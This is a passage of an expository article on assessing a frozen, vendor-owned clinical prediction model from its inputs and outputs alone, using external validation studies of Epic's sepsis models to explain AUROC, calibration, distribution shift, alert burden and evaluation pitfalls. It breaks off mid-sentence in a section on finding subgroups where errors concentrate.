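# Diagnosing a deployed predictive model from outside, without retraining it

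## Models that can be examined but not retrained

A predictive model is a trained function that turns a record or an image into a score or a class. For example, it might turn a loan application into a probability of default, or a patient's chart into a risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters a lot. Many organisations that rely on such models did not build them. A hospital, for example, might buy a sepsis score from the company behind its patient-record software. Every hour, the software uses each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to predict their risk, and it alerts a nurse if the risk is above a set level. The vendor's brochure reports good test results from other hospitals. The staff can see the inputs, the scores and, some days later, which patients fell ill, but not the formula. They have to decide whether to trust the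 score, and on which wards.

The model is frozen for this hospital, meaning that the staff cannot or may not change its parameters, the numbers set by training. They have outside access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Diagnosing the model means assessing its robustness (how well its performance holds up when inputs or populations change in a stated way) and identifying its failure modes (describable kinds of case in which it errs much more than usual). This is useful even if nobody can repair the model, because the hospital still controls how it uses the score. It can change the alert threshold, avoid using the score on a ward where it performs badly, add a second check, or cancel the contract.

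### Why retraining is ruled out

The most obvious reason a hospital cannot retrain a model is that a vendor owns it, and sells the score but keeps the code, the parameters and the training records. If the hospital built the model itself, the training data may have been deleted under a retention rule or left with a research partner whose agreement has ended. Retraining also takes computing power and engineers that a small hospital may not be able to afford.

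Local data are seldom enough to retrain the model. If 100 patients a year develop sepsis on the wards in question, that is too few to fit a model with hundreds of inputs, but enough for a useful check. If the model detects 80 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is roughly 72% to 88%. Diagnosis is often possible where retraining isn't, because measuring one proportion takes far less data than estimating a whole model.

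Regulation can also keep a model at a fixed version. In the United States, some prediction software counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, as the consultancy McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and, once the agency has reviewed the plan, make them without a further submission. This option does not help a hospital that wants to adjust the vendor's model itself. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, newer FDA guidance includes a risk score among its examples of software on which the agency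 will not enforce device rules, provided that the inputs have established relevance to the recommendation. Hospitals that use such a score have even more reason to check it themselves.

Banks have the most developed official guidance on models whose internals they cannot see. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, superseded SR 11-7, the April 2011 US supervisory letter cited in older writing on model validation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, withdrew its own version in a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The text attached to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has a section on vendor products. There the agencies accept that a bank may never receive a vendor model's code, data or methodology, but say that the principles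 of model risk management "remain applicable". They describe sound practice as learning what one can about the model's design and development data, then continuing to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. This leaves the burden on the user, as in the hospital's case. The guidance is not enforceable, leaves out generative AI, and mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets.

### Grades of access

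Auditors usually sort access by how much of the system they can open. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish black-box access (send queries, observe outputs), white-box access (inspect parameters and intermediate computations) and outside-the-box access (read code, documentation, data and internal test results). The hospital has only the black-box kind; the case for demanding more belongs with the mathematical limits on queries. But "black-box" covers situations that differ a great deal in practice:

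- Stored predictions with outcomes. The hospital has a log of past scores and knows what happened to each patient. It can measure errors directly.
- Stored predictions without outcomes. The log exists, but the outcomes are late, missing or never recorded. The hospital can see that scores or inputs have drifted, but not, without further assumptions, whether errors have increased.
- Free querying with scores. The staff can submit any record they like, including invented ones, and get back a number. They can raise a patient's heart rate by ten beats and watch the predicted risk move.
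- Free querying with classes only. The model returns "alert" or "no alert". The staff can find the heart rate at which the answer flips, but every change that falls short of flipping it is invisible.

These grades can be combined. If a hospital can query the model freely and has old charts with known outcomes, it can run the charts through the model and match each prediction to its outcome, which querying alone never supplies. Recorded outcomes can also be incomplete in a misleading way. If doctors order the confirming test only for patients they already suspect have the disease, the log has outcomes for only those patients, a problem known as selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with a black-box model used on a new population, with outcomes for only some of the cases.

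### Four questions about one model

People who ask whether a model "works" may want any of four answers, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Measuring how well a model works at a particular site requires local cases with known outcomes, and the result is a few averages. The vendor's brochure can't provide these, as hospitals found with the sepsis models from Epic, a large US supplier of health record software.

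Average performance can hide a group of patients for whom the sepsis score is nearly useless. Breaking performance down by group can reveal the problem. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 29 tools for diagnosing image models from inputs and outputs, trace the approach to a 2009 study of pedestrian detectors, which broke performance down by how large the pedestrian appeared and whether something blocked the view. As in that study, it is useful to describe cases by properties that the model's training did not use. For the sepsis score, those might be the ward, the shift on duty or the patient's first language.

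To find out why a model got worse, the hospital compares two periods or two sites and tries to divide the drop in performance among causes such as different patients, different medicine, or a broken data feed. These causes have different remedies, so a hospital that measures the drop correctly but blames the wrong cause can still make a bad decision.

Past outcomes alone cannot show what would break a model, because the conditions that would break it may not have occurred yet. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that robustness is specific to a condition, and that evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to others. A testable claim therefore has to name the model, the performance it must keep and the change it must withstand. For example, it might state that the sepsis score still catches 75% of cases when one in five laboratory values is missing.

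### Measuring performance on 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital has followed 1,000 patients, of whom 100 developed sepsis. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model gives only three different scores.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 3% | 700 | 20 | 680 | 2.9% |
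| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the alert goes off at a predicted risk of 20% or more, there are 300 alerts, 80 of them for patients who developed sepsis. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model catches, is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition who trigger no alert, is 680 of 900, or about 76%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 of 300, or about 27%, so nearly three in four of the alerts nurses receive are false. If the hospital raises the threshold to 50% without changing the model, positive predictive value rises to 40% and specificity to 93%, but sensitivity falls to 40%.

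AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on an alert level. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. Each of the 40 septic patients in the top row outscores 840 patients without sepsis and ties with 60, which adds 840 + 30 = 870 to the total. Each of the 40 in the middle row adds 680 + 80 = 760, and each of the 20 in the bottom row adds 340. The total is 72,000, so the AUROC is 72,000 / 90,000 = 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

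Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. This model is well calibrated in the lower two rows but overestimates the risk in the top one, where it predicts 50% and only 40% of patients fall ill. AUROC doesn't reflect this kind of error because it depends only on how the scores rank patients, so a ward needs more than the AUROC quoted in a brochure. If a software update halved every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.80, but patients who used to score 20% would score 10% and trigger no alert, and sensitivity would drop from 80% to 40%.

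### Ways for the data to shift

All these figures come from reference data, which are cases with known outcomes on which somebody has measured the model. The deployment data, the cases it is used on, may differ, and any difference in how the cases are distributed is a distribution shift. Terminology varies. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists eight terms in common use, including "dataset shift", "concept drift" and "data fracture". If *x* is the input and *y* the outcome, one can factor the joint distribution p(x, y) as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and then ask which factor changed.

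| Kind of shift | What changes | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) changes, p(y given x) stays | A new geriatric ward brings in more 85-year-olds, with the same risk as earlier patients with identical charts |
| Outcome shift (concept shift) | p(y given x) changes | Doctors start antibiotics sooner, so fewer patients with a given chart go on to develop sepsis |
| Label shift | p(y) changes, p(x given y) stays | In a quiet summer half as many patients have sepsis, but those who do look the same on paper |
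| Data-pipeline fault | The recording of x changes, the patients do not | The laboratory switches units for lactate, a blood marker, and a value of 2 arrives as 18 |

Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even when the relation between chart and illness stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* explains that a model's average error rises if the inputs it errs on more often become more common. Suppose the sepsis model misjudges 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If the share of older patients grows from 20% to 60%, its overall error rises from 8% to 14%, even though the model and its error rate within each group haven't changed.

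Label shift needs more care because it also changes p(y | x), though in a predictable way. If the share of patients with sepsis in the table falls from 10% to 5%, and the distribution of scores within the septic and non-septic groups stays the same, then sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change. The model still distinguishes the two groups as well as before. But the positive predictive value falls from 27% to about 15%, so nurses see many more false alarms for each real case, and a score of 20% now corresponds to a true risk of about 11%.

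A data-pipeline fault can look just like covariate shift to anyone watching only the inputs, since lactate values rise in both cases. The difference matters because a technician can fix a unit error in an afternoon, whereas a change in the patients will last. Different kinds of change can also happen together, as when a new ward brings older patients and a different brand of monitor on the same day.

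### Why a good test score does not settle robustness

A model with excellent results on held-out data (cases kept back from training) may not cope best with such shifts. The standard argument for this comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a preprint that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) later published in a journal. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training, determines which of these models it returns, and the models may behave differently in use. In one of their experiments, models predicting acute kidney injury from health records had nearly equal test scores but diverged once the researchers altered the records. In another, models reading photographs of the retina differed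 in calibration on images from a type of camera absent from training.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later measured how arbitrary the choice can be in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each pairing of five medical image sets with four network designs, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. This gave 1,000 models, and they trained 500 more to study the effect of model size. Accuracy varied by up to 16% within a group, but for all but two of the 1,000 models, it was not significantly different from that of the best model in the group. Models that did well on the validation data, which developers use to choose among candidates, often did worse on the test data.

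Part of this is due to sample size, since a small test set cannot distinguish models that really do differ. The consequence for individual patients is the same either way. The models gave conflicting diagnoses on between 1.2% of images, for one design on blood cells, and 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and passing the disputed cases to a doctor. This is sensible advice for a developer, but a hospital that has bought only one model can't follow it. Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee safety, because all the models made the same mistake on some images.

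*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) suggests that it is hard to know in advance which patients the arbitrariness affects. Two clinical models, apparently a random forest and a logistic regression, showed a gap in 5.7% of patient subgroups. When the researchers compared five candidate models, 42.4% of subgroups had a gap between at least one pair, although not all five met the study's standard of near-equal performance. The ranking of subgroups by vulnerability in one portion of the data had a correlation of only 0.032 with the ranking in another, so a hospital could not safely rely on a ranking from someone else's study.

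A team that cannot retrain a model can still test it. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of a prostate cancer risk model, lists stress tests proposed in earlier work on underspecification: compare performance across subgroups, measure it on data from other populations, and change an input in a specific way to see whether the output responds consistently. The study adds a check on the direction of the model's response, in which the researchers vary one input, plot the model's average prediction, and look for places where the predicted risk falls although clinicians expect it to rise. A model with an excellent AUROC can still fail this check. Anyone who can query a model freely and get scores back can draw the plot.

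## Comparing predictions with recorded outcomes

The most direct way to diagnose a frozen model is to compare its stored predictions with what later happened. Hospitals have done this repeatedly with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model. For each hospital stay, the examiner determines from the chart whether and when sepsis began, discards any scores from after that point, and compares the rest with the outcome. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide what counts as sepsis, which patients to include and which of a patient's many scores to use. These decisions greatly affect the results, and researchers have obtained AUROCs for version 2 ranging from 0.53 to 0.94.

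### Version 1: one formula for every hospital

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 using a weighted sum of a patient's inputs. Every hospital that used it ran the same fixed weights, so it is a clear example of a frozen model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The software had recalculated a score every 15 minutes during these stays. The study's definition of sepsis combined the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a second rule, which required a diagnostic code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition,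 sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It therefore caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The other 6,128 flagged stays were among the 35,903 without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 83%.

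Wong, Otles and colleagues also examined what the alerts would have added to ordinary care. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, only 7% of all the patients with sepsis. This number is arguably more useful than the AUROC to a hospital deciding whether to keep the alert, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics changes little.

Epic disputed the findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment. It also said they had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, whereas ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.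 The point about the threshold is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the 0.63, and a higher one would have caught fewer than a third of the cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better explanation for the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said that Epic's analysis rested on a different definition of sepsis, but wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise, and when. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

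Michigan might still have been an unusual hospital. A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 of the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

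For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. At the hospitals in between, the AUROC did not fall consistently as the sepsis rate rose. It was 0.70 at a hospital where the rate was 8.2% and 0.60 at one where it was 6.5%. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or other illnesses, and other methods are needed to work out how much each cause contributes to a difference in performance.

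Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65. They estimated that 99.7% of the variation among the 11 results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't assume its own result would be close to 0.65. Version 1's performance still matters because more than 100 organisations were using it in August 2025.

### Version 2 in four health systems

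Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can adjust its parameters using records of its own past patients. A hospital that does this no longer has a frozen model, and a good result there describes its adjusted copy. The methods for checking version 2 are the same, though, and the studies are larger and more careful.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, starting when version 2 went live at each site. All four had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study can't show how the unadjusted version performs. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires suspected infection and a two-point rise on an organ failure scale. They inferred suspected infection from a culture order and at least two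 doses of antibiotics close together. To compare the sites on equal terms, they found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
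| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

One can recompute the positive predictive value from the other rows, which is a useful check on any published evaluation. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, and the model caught 60% of them, or 24.6. The other 959 did not have sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of them, or 163. So

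positive predictive value = 24.6 / (24.6 + 163) ≈ 13%,

which agrees with the table. The same sum explains why MetroHealth has the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common there, so even a small rate of false alarms among healthy patients outnumbered the true ones.

The scores are not probabilities, and the threshold row shows that a threshold that suits one site may not suit another, so a vendor's recommended threshold is at best a starting point. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

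The last row of the table shows the share of sepsis cases excluded from the evaluation. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The model gave no usable warning for any of them, so the alert would catch 60% of the remaining 70% in time, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis patients. The same calculation gives 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory.

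Wong, Currey and colleagues also calculated version 1's scores in the background for the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%, so version 2 was better at every site. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between separate studies, because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas, because version 2 had been adjusted locally and staff saw only its alerts, which may have affected who had a recorded diagnosis.

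### Choosing what counts as sepsis, and in whom

Sepsis has no single test, and hospitals use several definitions for different purposes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's performance depends on the definition. They trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then tested it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024, without showing anyone the scores.

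| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Federal reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The precision-recall area is roughly the average positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, and it tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. The model does best on SEP-1 when measured by AUROC, but on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained to predict, when measured by precision-recall area. A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same scores and the same patients.

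Part of the difference may come from timing. The three definitions place sepsis onset at different times, with a median of 1.7 hours after arrival for the Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 for SEP-1. A later onset time gives the model more laboratory results and more chances to produce a high score before the deadline. The AUROCs rise in the same order, but the definitions also differ in other ways, so timing is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

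No definition of the outcome is neutral, so the choice should depend on what the hospital wants from the model. A hospital that bought the model to improve its federal quality figures should test it against SEP-1. One that wants to treat infections earlier needs a definition that its own doctors agree describes the patients they would want to hear about. In either case, the hospital should choose the definition before looking at the results.

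The choice of patients matters even more than the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The AUROC was higher for all encounters because about 70% of the patients without sepsis in this study had visited the emergency department and gone home. Most of the pairs that make up the AUROC therefore compared somebody with sepsis to somebody well enough to leave. Ranking such a pair correctly is much easier than picking out the patient on a ward of sick people who is about to develop sepsis.

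The results by location fit this explanation. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that plans to use the score on its wards should ask for the ward figure rather than rely on the 0.89. It will also need a different threshold. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department, and even at 18 the model flagged 36% of them.

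### Counting patients or counting predictions

Version 2 produces 96 scores a day for each patient. An examiner can reduce these to one prediction per patient, usually by taking the highest score before sepsis began, or can judge each score separately by whether sepsis followed within a set time.

Counting by patient and counting by prediction can treat the same events very differently. Suppose a model scores a patient every 15 minutes, and every score in the 48 hours before sepsis begins is above the threshold. Counting by patient gives one success, while counting by prediction with a four-hour horizon gives 176 false alarms followed by 16 correct predictions.

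*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The study ran the "global" version 2 silently and without local adjustment, so it is also one of the few tests of version 2 as a frozen model. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted by patient, with about six false alerts for every true one. It dropped to 0.62 when counted by prediction with an eight-hour horizon, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

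Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual count by patient overstates the model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these stays lasted less than five hours, so there was little time for a false alarm. Nobody could do this calculation at the bedside, because it requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin.

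To count by prediction, they calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them. Late in the stay, the model therefore had to distinguish among only the patients still in hospital, which is the harder, ward-like comparison. Other researchers found a smaller gap. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.89 by patient to 0.84 by prediction with an eight-hour horizon, and across the four health systems it fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85 with a twelve-hour horizon. Those models had been adjusted locally, which may account for some of the difference. Counting by prediction generally lowers the AUROC, but a drop as large as 0.24 probably depends on the details.

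The burden of alerts is high in all these studies. Across the four health systems, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 above-threshold predictions for each one followed by sepsis within twelve hours. To reduce this burden, many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which muted the later alerts that would have mattered. The underlying scores were the same with and without muting, so a hospital should evaluate the alerts its staff will receive.

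The time window can change the assessment of a model just as much. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined version 1 of the model on 145,885 encounters in Houston, Texas. Over the whole stay, its sensitivity was 41.5% and its positive predictive value was 31.4%. When they counted only sepsis within six hours after an alert, the figures were 14.7% and 7.6%.

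Neither pair of numbers is quite what a doctor would want. The whole-stay figure counts as successes all 2,253 patients with sepsis who had an alert at some point, though half got it after sepsis had begun. The six-hour figure treats 1,703 of them as not having sepsis, because their alert came outside the six hours before onset. If they are counted as misses, the model gave a warning in those six hours for 550 of 5,433 patients with sepsis, or 10%.

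### Removing predictions made after doctors had acted

A sepsis model can look accurate because its inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses as input, so the score rises. The resulting alert is correct, but it comes after the doctor has begun to suspect sepsis.

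Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in version 1 using Michigan patients from 2018 to 2020. They computed the AUROC several times, each time discarding predictions made after an earlier point in the patient's care. The AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, 0.53 with only those made before a blood culture order, and 0.47 with only those made before the first sign of treatment of any kind. HealthITAnalytics misread the 0.87 as the share of cases in which the tool correctly flagged high-risk patients, a common mistake with AUROC.

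Jenna Wiens, who led the work, thought that some of the model's inputs might encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). This would also help explain how Epic could have arrived at 0.76 to 0.83 in good faith, since its definition of onset allowed for predictions made while doctors were acting.

Another possible explanation is that early prediction is harder. Discarding late predictions leaves the model with less information about patients who are not yet very ill, so any model would do worse. In the four-system study, Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, while version 1's performance dropped sharply on the same patients. So early prediction is possible to some extent from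 the same hospital records, and much of version 1's drop seems to come from its reliance on what doctors had already done.

Version 2 may still have some of this problem. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They saw no fall when they used orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off, and they concluded that there was no significant degradation. With the lactate cut-off, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would make sense if the remaining patients were sicker and more of them had sepsis. In that case, some of the fall in AUROC would come from the harder comparison rather than from the model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion. The published figures aren't enough to tell. A hospital repeating this test should report how many patients,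 and how many cases, remain after each cut-off.

Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues that organisations using the model had published on its benefits for patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A model with a poor AUROC could still benefit patients, for instance if its alerts remind busy staff to act on suspicions they already have. But the evidence that Epic's model does so is limited. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting better outcomes with the model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. That study compared two periods and used billing codes to identify cases. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the same number of people had died.

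### What the records leave out

Once staff respond to a model's alerts, the model influences the outcomes used to judge it, which can make it look better or worse than it is. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would go on to develop sepsis. If prompt treatment prevents organ failure in 8 of them, the records will contain 12 cases, and the positive predictive value will appear to be 12% instead of 20%.

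The opposite error arises because Sepsis-3 uses doctors' orders as its evidence of infection. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, as a precaution, for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection. That patient then meets the definition, so the alert counts as correct. Ostermayer et al. and Wong, Currey et al. acknowledge that live alerts may have affected their results in this way.

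Wong, Currey and colleagues give two reasons for only limited concern that alerts distorted the recorded outcomes. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after version 2 went live, and staff at all four sites were already used to alerts from version 1. However, the rate could have stayed the same because the alerts prevented some cases and created others. And if alerts do distort the outcomes, the distortion was probably already present under version 1.

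How much alerts can distort the records also depends on whether staff act on them. A commentary from October 2026, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. At a hospital like that, the alerts have probably changed few outcomes, so they have distorted the evaluation little but also helped few patients.

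Running the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues did, avoids the problem. The best time to do this is before the alerts go live. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off.

Running the model silently doesn't help with selective labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never receives a culture and antibiotics counts as not having sepsis, so if doctors miss a case that the model flags, the standard evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm. Yet these are the patients for whom an alert would be most valuable. Having doctors review a random sample of charts, including those of flagged patients who were never treated, would give some idea of how many such patients there are, though it takes time and reviewers sometimes disagree.

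### When a failed outside test proves little

A poor result on outside data can be due more to the test than to the model. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 patients kept back from training. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

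Missing data may explain part of the models' dramatic failure outside the setting they were built in. The Boston patients came from a public set of 100 records meant for practising with software, which lacked 7 of the models' 24 inputs, including appetite and several urine findings. Eniolade filled each gap with a typical value from the Indian data, the same for every patient. Only 23 of the 97 patients had kidney disease, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way. That is too wide to tell which of the five models did best, but far too narrow to explain a fall from 1.00.

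Eniolade counted a Boston patient as having the disease if an estimate of kidney function, calculated from age, sex and the level of creatinine in the blood, was below a cut-off. The five models received creatinine as an input. Ranking the patients by creatinine alone would have done much better than guessing, which makes it stranger that none of the models could.

Eniolade also recorded which diagnoses each model left open for each patient. The logistic regression left only one open for each of the 97 patients and was right for 23.7% of them, the same as the share who had kidney disease. It would have got this result by diagnosing every patient with the disease. If it did, one possible cause is a mismatch in units or coding between the two sets of records. Another is that hospital inpatients in general look ill compared with the people without kidney disease in the training data. The first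 would be a fault in the data pipeline and the second a real weakness of the model, but the published results aren't enough to tell which occurred.

Eniolade acknowledges most of this, calling the exercise a stress test and stating that it doesn't estimate performance in any real clinical setting. The internal result is just as suspect. Five quite different models all scored 1.00 on 61 patients, so the test was too easy to show how they would perform on harder cases. A hospital whose own check produces a similar collapse should examine the score distribution and confirm that every input is arriving correctly before blaming the vendor.

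### How many hospitals check

Many US hospitals report evaluating their predictive models locally. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy and biases* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey that 2,425 hospitals answered. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that bought theirs, although purchased models need evaluation more because they are less likely to suit the hospital's patients.

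The next round of the survey, from 2024, shows some improvement. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and that four in five of these had models from the supplier of their record software. Among the users, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models on local data, and 71% had checked all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. Only 41% of independent hospitals had checked all or most of their models, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system.

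These figures probably overstate how much hospitals know. Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and 15% of the users did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy. A hospital could also answer yes if the evaluation used data from "your hospital or health system", even if the data came only from other hospitals in its system. In the nine-hospital network, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and an evaluation of the whole network could easily have hidden the hospitals where the model was nearly useless.

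## Finding the subgroups where errors concentrate

A hospital that has matched its sepsis scores to outcomes can easily break the results down by ward, age or sex. But the patients for whom the score fails may share a combination of traits that nobody thought to check, such as being over 80, on dialysis and admitted at a weekend. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* notes that researchers sometimes call this problem hidden stratification. Search algorithms look for such groups automatically. They need only the inputs, prediction and outcome for each case, so many work without retraining the model or having access to its internals. The cases should not come from the training data, because a model can fit that data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

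Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state formally what the algorithms look for. Let ℓ be the loss on a case, which in the simplest version is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. A subgroup S qualifies if

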